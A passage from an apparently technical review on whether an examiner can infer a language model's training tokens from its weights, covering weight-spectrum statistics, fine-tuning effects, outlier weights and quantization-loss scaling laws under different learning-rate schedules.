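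The theory assumes that the update points in a random direction. Xie and Alanwar tested it on 18 LoRA adapters by scaling each one up and down and recording the strength at which an intruder first appeared. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82 percent of matrices, but guessing each adapter's median threshold for all of its matrices does equally well. The formula also predicted fairly well which of an adapter's matrices would develop intruders at lower strength (average rank correlation 0.66), and this is better evidence for the theory. Intruders typically appeared at 1.2 to 1.5 times lower strength than predicted.

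The share of matrices that cross the threshold depends mostly on the method and the model. Among rank-256 adapters at their normal strength, the share of matrices with an intruder was 0 percent for OLMo 2, 8 to 17 percent for Qwen and Llama, and 91 percent for Mistral. Full fine-tuning on the same data spread its update over hundreds of directions, and the strongest part outside the base model's main directions had 0.5 to 0.8 percent of the threshold strength. Released instruct models probably come closer, given the ceilings of 6 and 14 percent above, but even those ceilings are well short of the threshold.

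A small update can most strongly affect statistics fitted to the largest singular values, such as the exponent of a power law fitted to the upper tail of the spectrum, which some researchers use to judge how well trained a matrix is. The standard estimate of this exponent depends on the average of ln(σᵢ/σₘᵢₙ), where σₘᵢₙ is the smallest singular value in the fit. If the fit uses the top 100 values and the average is 0.50, a rank-16 update that doubles 16 of them raises the average by 16 × ln 2/100 ≈ 0.11, or 22 percent, though the same update can shift at most 0.4 percent of the full spectrum.

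### Outlier weights

Some models depend heavily on a few individual weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set between one and six such weights to zero in each of five models. They used positions that earlier researchers had found by tracing unusually large activations. In Llama-3-8B, zeroing three of the 8 billion weights cut accuracy on four-choice science questions from 80.8 to 25.1 percent, which is chance level. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity (e to the power of the loss) from 13 to about 48,000.

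They also zeroed the two largest weights in five other models and saw no effect, so an unusually large weight is not necessarily important. Those models may still have critical weights elsewhere, because they chose the weights by size without looking at activations.

Even a small update can substantially change statistics such as the largest weight or the kurtosis, which averages fourth powers and so depends heavily on outliers. Changing a single weight is enough to affect either one. Ordinary fine-tuning may barely change the outliers, but there is little evidence for this. Subramanian and colleagues found that LoRA training changed the average size of the outliers in OLMo-1B by only 0.03 percent, but they applied LoRA to attention matrices, and most of the largest weights are in MLP matrices. When they trained only the outliers and froze everything else, some outliers changed by as much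 as 31 percent and accuracy fell to chance. In a single run, training the same number of randomly chosen weights slightly improved the model.

The table sorts common statistics by how far a light update can move them.

| Statistic | Ceiling | Can a light update move it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | ρ; about ρ²/2 if the update is unrelated to the old weights | Barely: 0.5% for an unrelated update at ρ = 10% |
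| Distribution of weight values | k/(mn) if k entries change | Barely |
| Bulk of the spectrum | r places for a rank-r update; total drift at most ρ | Barely |
| Smallest singular values | σ₁(ΔW), which may exceed them | Yes |
| Exponent fitted to the spectral tail | Loose, since a few directions can change much of the fitted range | Yes, especially with LoRA |
| Largest singular value, stable rank | σ₁(ΔW), which one direction can make large | Yes, though ordinary full fine-tuning moves them much less than LoRA can |
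| Outlier weights | None | Yes, possibly at the cost of breaking the model |

### What leaves a working model

These limits apply to every matrix update, including ones that would destroy the model. An experiment by Altaf shows that a stable spectrum is little evidence that a model still works. Other researchers had noticed that post-training barely changes the entropy effective rank of the weight matrices, and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial. Altaf compared the real update to each weight matrix with a random Gaussian matrix scaled to the same Frobenius norm. In all seven base and instruct pairs, both kinds of update changed the effective rank of the weight matrices by at most 0.5 percent, and the real update changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times less than the random one.

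Altaf then tested what the random updates did to Qwen3-0.6B, using all 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | – |
| Base + random update, two draws | 4.1% and 4.8% | 0.50% |
| Base + real singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Instruct (real update) | 64.5% | 0.13% |
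| Instruct + random update | 11.9% | not reported |

Part of the fall came from rambling, with many answers hitting the length limit. But of the answers the randomly updated base models finished, only 7 to 8 percent were right, compared with 63 percent for the base model.

The real update's strongest direction was roughly 1.7 times as strong as the random update's, judging by their stable ranks. By Weyl's inequality, the random update therefore had a tighter limit on how far it could shift the weights' singular values, yet it ruined the model while the real update made it a useful assistant. Giving the random update the same singular values as the real one didn't prevent the damage, so the damage came from the update's directions. This was one small model and one task, and other models may tolerate random changes better.

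Loss on ordinary text does not separate working models from broken ones either. The base model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 18.1. It rose to 33.1 with either kind of random update and to 50.1 with the real update, because an assistant predicts plain web text poorly. Judged by perplexity alone, the instruct model would look more damaged than the randomly updated models.

The size of an update also poorly predicts how much it damages the model. Xie and Alanwar scaled up only those matrices of a rank-256 Mistral-7B adapter that were predicted to be past the intruder threshold, which raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340. Scaling up the other matrices by the same total norm raised it to 39. For Qwen and Llama, the contrast was only about 1.5 times.

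At its normal strength, though, the same Mistral adapter left a usable model. It put intruders in 91 percent of the matrices, and the model solved 64.6 percent of the GSM8K problems, but its score on a common-sense test fell from 62.6 to 53.4 percent. A developer who fine-tunes with LoRA for ordinary reasons can therefore release a model whose largest singular values no longer come from pretraining. An examiner who relies on those values would first need to check for intruders, which requires comparing the model with its base model.

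A statistic that barely moves under fine-tuning is useful only if it varies with pretraining. Altaf found effective ranks of 84 percent for the base version of Qwen3-0.6B and 86 percent for Qwen3-8B, a difference of two points. If Alibaba trained both on the 36 trillion tokens reported for the family, the smaller model saw about 13 times as many tokens per parameter. This comparison only hints at how much effective rank varies with pretraining, because the models also differ in size and shape. Fine-tuning that shifts effective rank by 0.5 percent moves it by about a fifth of the difference between the two models.

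## Weight spectra as a record of training

Ordinary instruction tuning barely changes the bulk of a weight matrix's spectrum. The spectrum could therefore help an examiner estimate a model's training compute, but only if pretraining changes it a lot and keeps changing it throughout. Most researchers who compare trained weights with random ones want to predict a model's quality, not its training length, but their measurements are relevant to both.

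### The spectrum of pure noise

Developers start pretraining from random weights, so probability theory fixes the starting point. Suppose a matrix has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the matrix is large, its singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Their density at strength σ is

P(σ) = √((σ₊² − σ²)(σ² − σ₋²)) / (π m s² σ)

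between the edges σ₋ = s(√n − √m) and σ₊ = s(√n + √m), and zero outside them.

With s = 0.02, the singular values of a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix have a quarter-circle density with edges at 0 and 2.56. For a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix with the same s, the edges are at 0.64 and 1.92. A singular value of 10 in a weight matrix of either size could not plausibly come from chance, so it must come from training.

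The law also shows why an examiner can't compare raw statistics between models of different shapes. In the matrices Altaf measured, the stable rank of noise ranged from 25 to 53 percent of full rank, depending only on the ratio of rows to columns.

### How training pulls the spectrum away

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the law with the trained weights of BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and a 410-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family that EleutherAI published with checkpoints saved during training. They took s from each matrix's own variance because regularization had greatly shrunk some of Llama's matrices.

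In all three models, the query matrices, which help decide which other tokens the model attends to, had many singular values above σ₊, while the attention-output matrices, which pass on the result, stayed much closer to the random law. Depth also mattered in Pythia, where a matrix in block 20 had far more large singular values than the same kind of matrix in block 2. A single average over the whole model therefore mixes matrices that training has changed a lot with others that still look nearly random.

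Altaf's averages for two small base models show the size of the total departure. Each statistic is a percentage of full rank.

| Statistic | Noise, Qwen2.5-0.5B shapes | Qwen2.5-0.5B base | Ratio | Noise, SmolLM2-360M shapes | SmolLM2-360M base | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 43.6 | 17.8 | 0.41 | 35.4 | 14.0 | 0.40 |
| Participation ratio | 75.4 | 53.7 | 0.71 | 66.8 | 48.8 | 0.73 |
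| Entropy effective rank | 92.8 | 84.6 | 0.91 | 90.8 | 84.1 | 0.93 |

Pretraining changed the effective rank by only 7 or 8 points but reduced the stable rank to about two fifths of its starting value. The two models' stable ranks are quite different, but they nearly agree when divided by the noise value, even though different companies trained the models on different text.

### The heavy-tail theory

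Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed that good training does more than push a few singular values past the edge. In their theory, the whole upper part of the spectrum comes to follow a power law. They work with the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values, λ = σ², and model their density above some cut-off λₘᵢₙ as

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues. To fit it, one chooses λₘᵢₙ, takes the k eigenvalues above it, and computes

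α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λₘᵢₙ)

For example, if the average of ln(λᵢ/λₘᵢₙ) is 1.0, then α = 2. The estimate depends on the cut-off unless the tail is a power law. It also depends on a small number of values. In the earlier example, a rank-16 update that doubles 16 of the 100 singular values in the fit lowers the exponent from 2.0 to 1.8.

Martin and Mahoney built the theory into WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that fits α for each layer without training or test data. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives the usual reading: an exponent between 2 and 4 indicates a well-regularized layer, one below 2 suggests overfitting, and one above 4 suggests an under-trained layer that is still close to random. The rank-16 update would carry a layer across the lower boundary. The upper boundary varies between sources. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which applies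 the tool to checkpoints from a Polish language model's preference training, puts well-trained layers between 2 and 6, so a layer with an exponent of 5 would look under-trained on the first reading and normal on the second.

The evidence for the theory is mostly correlational. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports heavy tails in nearly every pretrained architecture studied, across about 7,500 weight matrices, and a metric based on the exponent that correlated very well with average test accuracy across many series of models. Later work by the same school found strong correlations for image models when it compared models within one group. This restriction matters for an examiner because models in one series usually share a recipe and differ mainly in size, whereas an unknown model may not share its recipe with any model in the reference set.

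The newest version gives the theory a statistical basis. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, a group that includes Mahoney, derived a score from the "free energy", a Bayesian measure of how well a network's internal features suit its training data, where lower is better. Under their assumptions, one can compute it from the final layer's weights alone. If A is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues of WᵀW and G their geometric mean, the score is

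F = λA/2 − (ln G)/2 + ln(2π/λ)/2

where λ here stands for a regularization constant, not an eigenvalue. Setting λ = 1/A, the value that minimizes F, leaves half the logarithm of A/G plus a constant. A/G equals 1 when all the eigenvalues are equal and grows as they become more uneven, so at this setting a better score means a more even spectrum. That is hard to reconcile with the older idea that a heavier tail marks a better model. Their fitted curve also has an exponential cut-off, so it is no longer a pure power law.

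Wilson and colleagues report rank correlations between this score and accuracy of −0.71 across published image models, −0.66 across six sizes of Pythia and −0.77 across six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 in magnitude to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the language-model results are only suggestive. The score did not correlate with accuracy for vision transformers or for networks that use dropout before the last layer. The derivation also assumes that a network fits its training targets exactly, which large language models do not do.

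Within a single training run, the fit looks much better. For Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B, the score and a theoretical approximation to it correlated with test loss at about 0.97 to 0.99. But loss falls through most of a run, so any quantity that drifts in one direction will correlate with it. Wilson and colleagues also fixed λ using the step with the lowest test error, which someone with only the finished weights can't know. For image models, choosing λ separately at each step gave a poor correlation.

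*Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) reports an experiment that shows a limit of this approach. When only the share of wrong labels in the training data varied, the tail exponent of one layer predicted that share almost perfectly (R² = 0.984), but the prediction broke down when the training hyperparameters varied instead. An examiner has to deal with this harder case because developers keep their hyperparameters private.

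### Does the spectrum keep moving as training goes on?

Estimating D, the number of training tokens, is a different task from predicting a model's quality. It requires a statistic that changes steadily with the amount of training, including late in training, where the legally relevant comparisons lie.

The most direct evidence is discouraging for estimating training compute from weight spectra. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models of 124 and 355 million parameters and LLaMA-style models of 0.5 and 2 billion. To track the shape of each matrix's spectrum, they divided its singular values by their sum. In the smallest model, this normalized spectrum changed by up to about 0.01 per step during the first 1,000 steps, while the loss fell from about 10 to 4. The change per step then dropped to about 0.0001. One run of this model lasted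 20,000 steps, so its spectrum took shape in the first twentieth of training. The weights kept moving long afterwards, and the larger models showed the same pattern.

These results could still miss some slow drift. Zhang and colleagues judged stability partly by the cosine between the current spectrum and the final one, and cosines between spectra are always high because singular values are never negative. Even the quarter-circle spectrum of noise has a cosine of 0.85 with a perfectly flat spectrum. But much of the late movement seems to come from the learning rate. When they cut the learning rate tenfold, at steps 10,200 and 15,300, the step-to-step change in the spectrum dropped immediately. For a simplified one-layer model, they also proved an upper bound on this movement proportional to the learning rate divided by the weight norm.

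A statistic of model outputs shows the same timing more clearly. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) sorts the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens and fits an exponent to the top 500. For Pythia-410M, the exponent was 0.20 before training, 1.13 at step 512 and 1.57 at the end. For Pythia-1B, it was 1.16 at step 512 and 1.62 at the end. About two thirds of the change in the smaller model therefore came in the first 0.4 percent of the 143,000 training steps. If the rest of the change was linear in the logarithm of the step count, doubling the number of steps would raise the exponent by about 0.05, which is as large as the final gap between the two models. Any small difference in recipe would then cause the error in ln D that the earlier formula describes.

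Some statistics also change direction during training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tracked one MLP matrix in each of four Pythia models, with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, during training. The singular values first grew at unequal rates and then contracted. A statistic that rises and later falls takes the same value at two training lengths, so estimating training length from it gives two answers.

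In *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026), the stable rank of the attention matrices dropped sharply early in training and then gradually reached a plateau. The models had 254 million parameters and were trained on about 109 billion tokens, or more than 400 tokens per parameter. Stable rank could distinguish a barely trained model from a well-trained one, but the examiner's harder cases, such as telling 1,900 tokens per parameter from 2,600, probably fall far along the plateau.

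In both Pythia models that Wilson and colleagues followed, κ, a shape parameter of their fitted curve, rose during training. It might therefore serve as a steady measure of how much training a model has had, although the parameter that controls the exponential cut-off also rose and partly offset κ's effect on the spectrum. Both models were trained with the same recipe, so nobody knows whether κ reaches similar values under a different one. In the image models, κ stayed mostly fixed during training.

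The other late change is in the matrices' singular directions rather than their strengths. Staats and colleagues measured how closely each singular direction of a Pythia matrix lined up with the main patterns in the data flowing into it. The strongest directions had begun to line up after 1,000 steps, but in some MLP matrices the weakest did so only in the later phases of pretraining. Much of the effect of fine-tuning is also in these weakest directions. Removing the smallest singular values did little harm before fine-tuning on a task and much more afterwards. An examiner who looked for evidence of late pretraining in this part of the matrix would therefore be using weights that fine-tuning also changes.

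Weight norm is an unreliable measure of how much training a model has had if the developer used weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The final norm then depends heavily on the strength of the decay and on the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes that weights tend to grow throughout training, which holds only without weight decay.

As with loss, checkpoints from the middle of a run are an imperfect substitute for finished models trained on the same number of tokens, because the learning rate is still high at that point and affects the weight spectrum.

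### Recipes leave larger marks than tokens

The best controlled evidence comes from *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), in which Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues trained 108 models with the OLMo architecture. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and training used 8 to 128 billion tokens, or roughly 100 to 32,000 tokens per parameter. For each model, the team measured the entropy effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

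| What they varied | Range | Effective rank of the unembedding matrix | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 32 to 512 sequences | Higher with larger batches, mainly in small models | Best at a middle value |
| Weight decay | 0.01 to 0.5 | Higher with stronger decay | Depends on model size |
| Learning rate | Wide range around the recommended value | Little change | Strong effect |
| Final learning rate | 0 to 10 percent of the peak | Higher at 10 percent | Worse at 10 percent |
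| Training tokens | 8 to 128 billion | Higher with more tokens | Better with more tokens |

An examiner can't tell how much of the steady rise in the last row came from the extra tokens, because larger batches raise the effective rank on their own. To keep the long runs affordable, Kulkarni and colleagues raised the batch size along with the token budget, from 32 sequences at 8 billion tokens to 512 at 128 billion. Batch size and weight decay each had clear effects at a fixed budget of 8 billion tokens.

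In the same experiment, effective rank tracked loss only loosely. Among models with nearly the same loss, it ranged from 40 to 80 percent at 28 million parameters and from 10 to 80 percent at 4 million. Across all 108 models, the rank correlation between effective rank and loss was −0.70, but it fell to −0.21 after Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for model size and token budget. This mostly counts against using effective rank to judge quality. An examiner still can't tell from this result whether effective rank and loss both depended on token budget or only on model size, which anyone can count from the weights.

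Architecture can affect a model's weight spectrum as much as any training setting. In small Pythia models, loss gets worse towards the end of a long run, and earlier researchers blamed a collapse in the effective rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model that matched Pythia-14M except that it processed attention and the MLP one after the other instead of in parallel. Pythia-14M's effective rank dropped sharply at the end of training, but their model's did not. A second version, trained on 8 billion tokens with small batches, had a much lower effective rank, yet its loss did not get worse. An examiner who calibrated on Pythia checkpoints might mistake the late drop for a general sign of long training.

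These effects may shrink in large models. Kulkarni and colleagues found that batch size changed the effective rank only slightly in their wider models. They suggested this was because halving the effective rank means losing 32 directions in a matrix 64 wide but 384 in one 768 wide. Weight matrices in current models are thousands of columns wide. But the effect of training length may also shrink with width, in which case greater width would not help an examiner.

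All 108 models used the AdamW optimizer. Many developers now use Muon, which gives every direction in an update roughly equal strength. This should leave a more even spectrum than AdamW does after the same number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that the spectrum in GPT-2 Small settled early under both Muon and an Adam-type optimizer, but after that it moved about a tenth as much per step under Muon. They compared speeds of change, so it is not yet known whether the two optimizers produce spectra of the same final shape. Until it is, reference models trained with one optimizer are a doubtful guide to models trained with the other.

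The data a model trains on first can also change where its spectrum starts. Before ordinary pretraining, Cheng and colleagues trained some models on about 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic data, roughly 2 percent of the total. One version trained on formal derivations, in which each line follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic, such as inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". Others trained on bracket-matching languages or simple algorithms such as sorting. A baseline model trained on natural text from the start.

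The models that had seen symbolic data began ordinary pretraining with a lower stable rank in their attention matrices than the baseline. Stable rank kept falling throughout the symbolic stage when the data were logical derivations, but levelled off almost at once with the other two kinds of data. After 109 billion tokens of text, the logic-trained model's perplexity was only 1 percent lower than the baseline's (11.07 against 11.18). An examiner who took a low stable rank as a sign of long training would have overestimated the tokens these models had seen, at least early in pretraining. The examiner could not have detected the symbolic stage from the final vocabulary, because Cheng and colleagues discarded the symbolic token embeddings. They ran each full-length condition once, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the lasting difference they report is in the models' internal activations,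 which an examiner can't read from the weights alone.

### Fine-tuning against recipe

Altaf's figures for the seven pairs of released base and instruct models imply that instruction tuning moved the effective rank by no more than about 0.3 percent. If the two-point gap between Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B described earlier comes entirely from their 13-fold difference in tokens per parameter, the effective rank falls by about 0.8 points each time tokens per parameter grow by a factor of e. On that scale, instruction tuning would change the estimate of D by at most a factor of 1.4, while a two-point difference caused by the training recipe would change it by a factor of 13. This slope is a rough guess, but a shallower one would make both errors larger.

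Stable rank varies more with fine-tuning because it depends on the inverse square of the largest singular value. Under the earlier ceilings, that value could change by at most about 6 percent in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 14 percent in SmolLM2-360M. Instruction tuning could therefore move the Qwen model's stable rank from 17.8 percent to anywhere between 16 and 20, and the SmolLM2 model's from 14.0 percent to anywhere between 11 and 19. Real updates probably move it less, because they would reach these limits only if their strongest directions lined up with those of the base matrix. But the two base models differ by only about 3 percent after correction for shape, so fine-tuning could in principle affect stable rank more than the difference between these two recipes does.

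Fine-tuning moves weights much further than these figures when the new task is far from pretraining. Turkoglu and colleagues measured how much of the space spanned by a matrix's 32 leading singular directions survives fine-tuning, where 1 means all of it. Ordinary image models stayed close to 1, but satellite-image models averaged about 0.54. An examiner could not treat the leading singular directions of the satellite-image models as a record of their pretraining.

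For ordinary assistants, though, differences in training recipe are a larger problem than fine-tuning, at least for effective rank. Kulkarni and colleagues' 28-million-parameter models spanned 40 points at nearly equal loss, while instruction tuning moved Altaf's models by about a quarter of a point. The two figures come from different matrices, since Altaf left out the output matrix that Kulkarni and colleagues studied, and tiny models probably exaggerate the spread. Even if the spread were ten times smaller in a large model, not knowing the batch size and weight decay would still cause far more error than not knowing whether the model had been fine-tuned.

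## Quantization loss as evidence of tokens trained per parameter

Most of a weight spectrum takes shape early in pretraining, so it is weak evidence of how long the rest of the run lasted. An examiner who can run the model can also measure its quantization loss, which is how much worse it predicts text after its weights are rounded to much lower precision. This loss seems to keep changing for longer. In 2024, two research groups reported that it grows with the amount of training, and one published a formula for it. In 2025, other researchers argued that much of the growth came from the learning-rate schedule and not from the number of tokens.

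### Rounding weights to a few bits

To run a model on cheaper hardware, people often cut its 16-bit weights to 4 bits each, which reduces the memory it needs to about a quarter. Doing this without retraining the model is called post-training quantization.

Four bits allow only 16 values and three bits only 8, so the software handles the weights in small groups, typically of 128, and stores a more precise scale factor for each group. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.07. The 4-bit integers run from −8 to 7, so a step of 0.01 puts the largest weight at 7. A weight of 0.034 is 3.4 steps, which rounds to 3, and the model then computes with 0.030. The 3-bit integers run from −4 to 3, so the step has to be about 0.023, and the same weight becomes 0.023. Its rounding error is therefore 0.011 at 3 bits, compared with 0.004 at 4 bits.

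This simple method, round-to-nearest, treats all weights alike. Two popular alternatives, GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model and use the inputs that each layer receives to keep the layer's output close to the original. GPTQ rounds the weights of a matrix in stages, and after each stage it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for the change in the output. AWQ finds the columns that multiply the largest inputs, where rounding errors change the output most. It scales those columns up before rounding and scales their inputs down by the same factor, which makes the rounding error smaller relative to the weights.

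The quantization loss, δ, is the loss of the rounded model minus the loss of the original on the same text. At 4 bits it is usually small. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded most of the weights of Qwen3-32B to a 4-bit format without using any sample text. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 0.43 percentage points. The loss rose by 0.019 on web text, 0.034 on Wikipedia text and 0.040 on school arithmetic problems. The choice of text alone can change δ by a factor of two, so an examiner has to use the same text for the unknown model and the reference models.

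### The law

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, pretrained 465 models with 30, 60, 110 or 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, at training precisions from 3 to 16 bits. The longest runs of the smallest model used almost 900 tokens per parameter.

For the models trained in 16 bits, they applied GPTQ at several bit widths and measured δ. It rose with the number of training tokens at every model size. With the same number of tokens, it was lower in larger models. It also grew exponentially as they removed bits. They summarized all this in one formula:

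δ = C × (D^γD / N^γN) × exp(−P/γpost)

where P is the number of bits left after rounding and C, γD, γN and γpost are fitted constants. The formula accounts for 97 percent of the variation in δ among these models (R² = 0.97). An extended version, which covers models trained at any precision, reaches 0.90 on more than 1,000 measurements.

The appendix gives γD = 0.507, γN = 0.344 and γpost = 0.591. With these values, removing one bit multiplies δ by exp(1/0.591), or about 5.4. That is roughly what we would expect if loss rises with the square of the rounding error, since the 3-bit steps in the earlier example are 2.3 times as wide as the 4-bit steps, and 2.3² is about 5.3. Kumar and colleagues warn that their constants depend on the architecture and the data, and they trust the form of the law more than the numbers.

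Their explanation is that a model packs more information into its weights as it trains on more text, so the same disturbance to them destroys more of it. They also speculate that skills learned late in training build on features learned early, so damage to those features would spread to the later skills.

The paper describes δ as approximately a power of D/N because γD and γN are similar, but this approximation is poor over a wide range of model sizes. If N and D both grow fiftyfold, D/N stays the same but δ rises by a factor of 50^(0.507 − 0.344), or about 1.9. An examiner comparing models of different sizes therefore needs to correct for N separately.

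The examiner also has to use the difference between the two losses, δ, and not just the loss of the rounded model. Longer training lowers the original loss but raises δ. For the 30-million-parameter model at low precision, δ eventually rose faster than the original loss fell, so the rounded loss fell and then rose as D grew. Two very different training lengths can therefore give the same rounded loss.

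Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with AWQ and round-to-nearest as with GPTQ, with slightly different constants. Later researchers have not settled on one formula. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares laws including a 2025 one for models trained with rounding, which keeps the factor D^γD/N^γN, and a 2024 one for post-training quantization, whose rounding term depends on N but not on D.

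In *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024) reached a conclusion similar to the Kumar group's. According to *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025), Ouyang's group also fitted scaling laws for rounded models and found that rounding degrades models more after training on more data. Ouyang's group took its measurements from checkpoints at different points in training.

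### From quantization loss to tokens

To estimate D, an examiner can compare the unknown model with a reference model, rounding both to the same number of bits. The constant C and the term for the bits then cancel, leaving

D = D_ref × (δ/δ_ref)^(1/γD) × (N/N_ref)^(γN/γD)

With the published constants, 1/γD is 1.97 and γN/γD is 0.68. Since γD is about a half, δ grows roughly with the square root of D. Estimating D from δ therefore means roughly squaring δ, which magnifies any error in it. If δ is 10 percent too high, the estimate of D is 21 percent too high. If δ is off by a factor of two, the estimate is off by a factor of 3.9.

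Suppose the reference model is Llama-3-8B, with 15 trillion tokens, and that its quantization loss at 3 bits is 0.10. (The 0.10 is made up.) The examiner then measures 0.12 on another model with 8 billion parameters. The formula gives

D = 15 trillion × 1.2^1.97 ≈ 21.5 trillion tokens

which is 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the limit in the proposed treaty ban. If the extra 0.02 came from a difference in training recipe, the examiner would be accusing a developer who had kept to the limit.

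The accuracy an examiner needs depends on the case. For the 405-billion-parameter model, δ would be twice as large at 39 tokens per parameter as at 10. For the 8-billion-parameter model, δ would be only 19 percent larger at 21 trillion tokens than at 15 trillion. Sampling noise should be manageable in both cases, because the examiner can run as much text as needed through both versions of the model, but differences in recipe are harder to remove.

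If the law holds, quantization loss has an advantage over ordinary loss and weight spectra, which change little late in training. Each doubling of the training tokens raises δ by 42 percent, however long the model has already trained, so δ would be most useful for overtrained models. But the law may not hold for the models an examiner is likely to meet. They are 36 to 1,800 times larger than the largest model used in the fit, and their developers may have used a different learning-rate schedule.

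### The learning-rate confound

Every run in Kumar and colleagues' main experiments used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly and then falls along half a cosine wave until the run ends. Because the learning rate falls as tokens accumulate, a rise in δ during a run could come from the lower learning rate or from the additional tokens.

Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule instead. After a short warmup, the learning rate stays constant for most of the run and then drops quickly at the end (the cooldown). The model trains on trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate, so the effect of token count can be separated from that of the learning rate.

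Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues applied GPTQ at 3 and 4 bits to hundreds of checkpoints from six open training efforts, covering models with up to 32 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. They report δ as a fraction of the original loss, which should matter little here because the loss changes slowly late in training.

The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. Its learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens and then fell over roughly the last trillion. The quantization error rose quickly early in training and then stayed about level for trillions of tokens. When the learning rate fell, the error jumped far more than at any earlier point. A 1.3-billion-parameter model from the OpenSci project followed the same pattern. For the OLMo 2 models, the learning rate went through a long cosine decay and then a short, steep linear one.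 The error climbed gently during the cosine decay and sharply during the linear one.

They also ran a controlled experiment on a model with 160 million parameters. They trained it at a constant learning rate for up to 100 billion tokens, branching off copies at several earlier points, starting at 12 billion, and giving each copy its own cooldown. All the finished models had comparable quantization error, though their training budgets ranged from about 75 to 625 tokens per parameter. The table compares these results with what the law implies, using γD = 0.507.

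| Run | Tokens | Rise in δ that the law implies | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, constant learning rate | 5 to 10 trillion | 42% | About level |
| SmolLM3, falling learning rate | 10 to 11 trillion | 5% | Sharpest rise of the run |
| 160-million-parameter model, after cooldown | 12 to 100 billion | 190% | Comparable |

The team then repeated the original experiment with models of 70 and 160 million parameters. With cosine schedules, the error rose with the token budget, as the law predicts. With warmup-stable-decay schedules, it rose more slowly in the 70-million-parameter model and not at all in the larger one. The loss before rounding could also be lower than with the cosine schedule.

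To check whether their result depended on the cosine schedule, Kumar and colleagues retrained the 30-million-parameter model with a linearly decreasing learning rate, and δ still rose with D/N. But the linear schedule also lowers the learning rate throughout the run, so this check does not separate the two causes. The checkpoints that Ouyang and colleagues measured have a similar problem.

The SmolLM3 result is less relevant to an examiner than it first appears, because examiners receive finished models, and developers lower the learning rate before finishing almost all of them. An examiner needs to know whether δ differs between finished models that trained for different lengths of time. Only the small controlled runs test this directly, and they do not rule out an effect of the number of tokens. The error rose slightly even at a constant learning rate. The 70-million-parameter model, which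 still showed some growth, had seen more than twice as many tokens per parameter at any given budget as the 160-million-parameter model. A real but weaker effect that appears mainly in heavily overtrained models would fit these results, and many small commercial models are heavily overtrained. Neither group trained models with billions of parameters to several different budgets under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which would settle the question.

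### Curvature

Both groups suspect that the underlying cause is the shape of the loss around the finished weights. Near a minimum, a small error e in the weights raises the loss by about

ΔL ≈ ½ eᵀHe

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the errors in individual weights are independent and have mean square ε², the average rise is ½ε² tr(H), where tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Loss therefore rises more when the rounding is coarser or when the loss curves up more steeply around the weights. The same formula covers random noise added to the weights. The largest eigenvalue, usually called the sharpness, gives the curvature in the steepest direction.

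A simple example shows how the learning rate could affect curvature. For a single weight x with loss ½hx², where h is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηh)x. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves x farther from it. A large learning rate therefore keeps a model out of sharply curved minima, and lowering the rate lets it settle in them. Real training is noisier and uses more complicated optimizers, but it seems to follow the same tendency.

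Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated the curvature of the 160-million-parameter model's loss throughout training, using 100 passages of held-out text. At a constant learning rate, the largest eigenvalue rose early on, while the others stayed small and the trace remained stable. During the cooldowns, all 25 eigenvalues they tracked increased and the trace jumped, much as the quantization error did. Models trained with higher peak learning rates had lower curvature and lower quantization error. Rounding moved these models further from their original weights, but their loss rose less because the loss surface around them was flatter.

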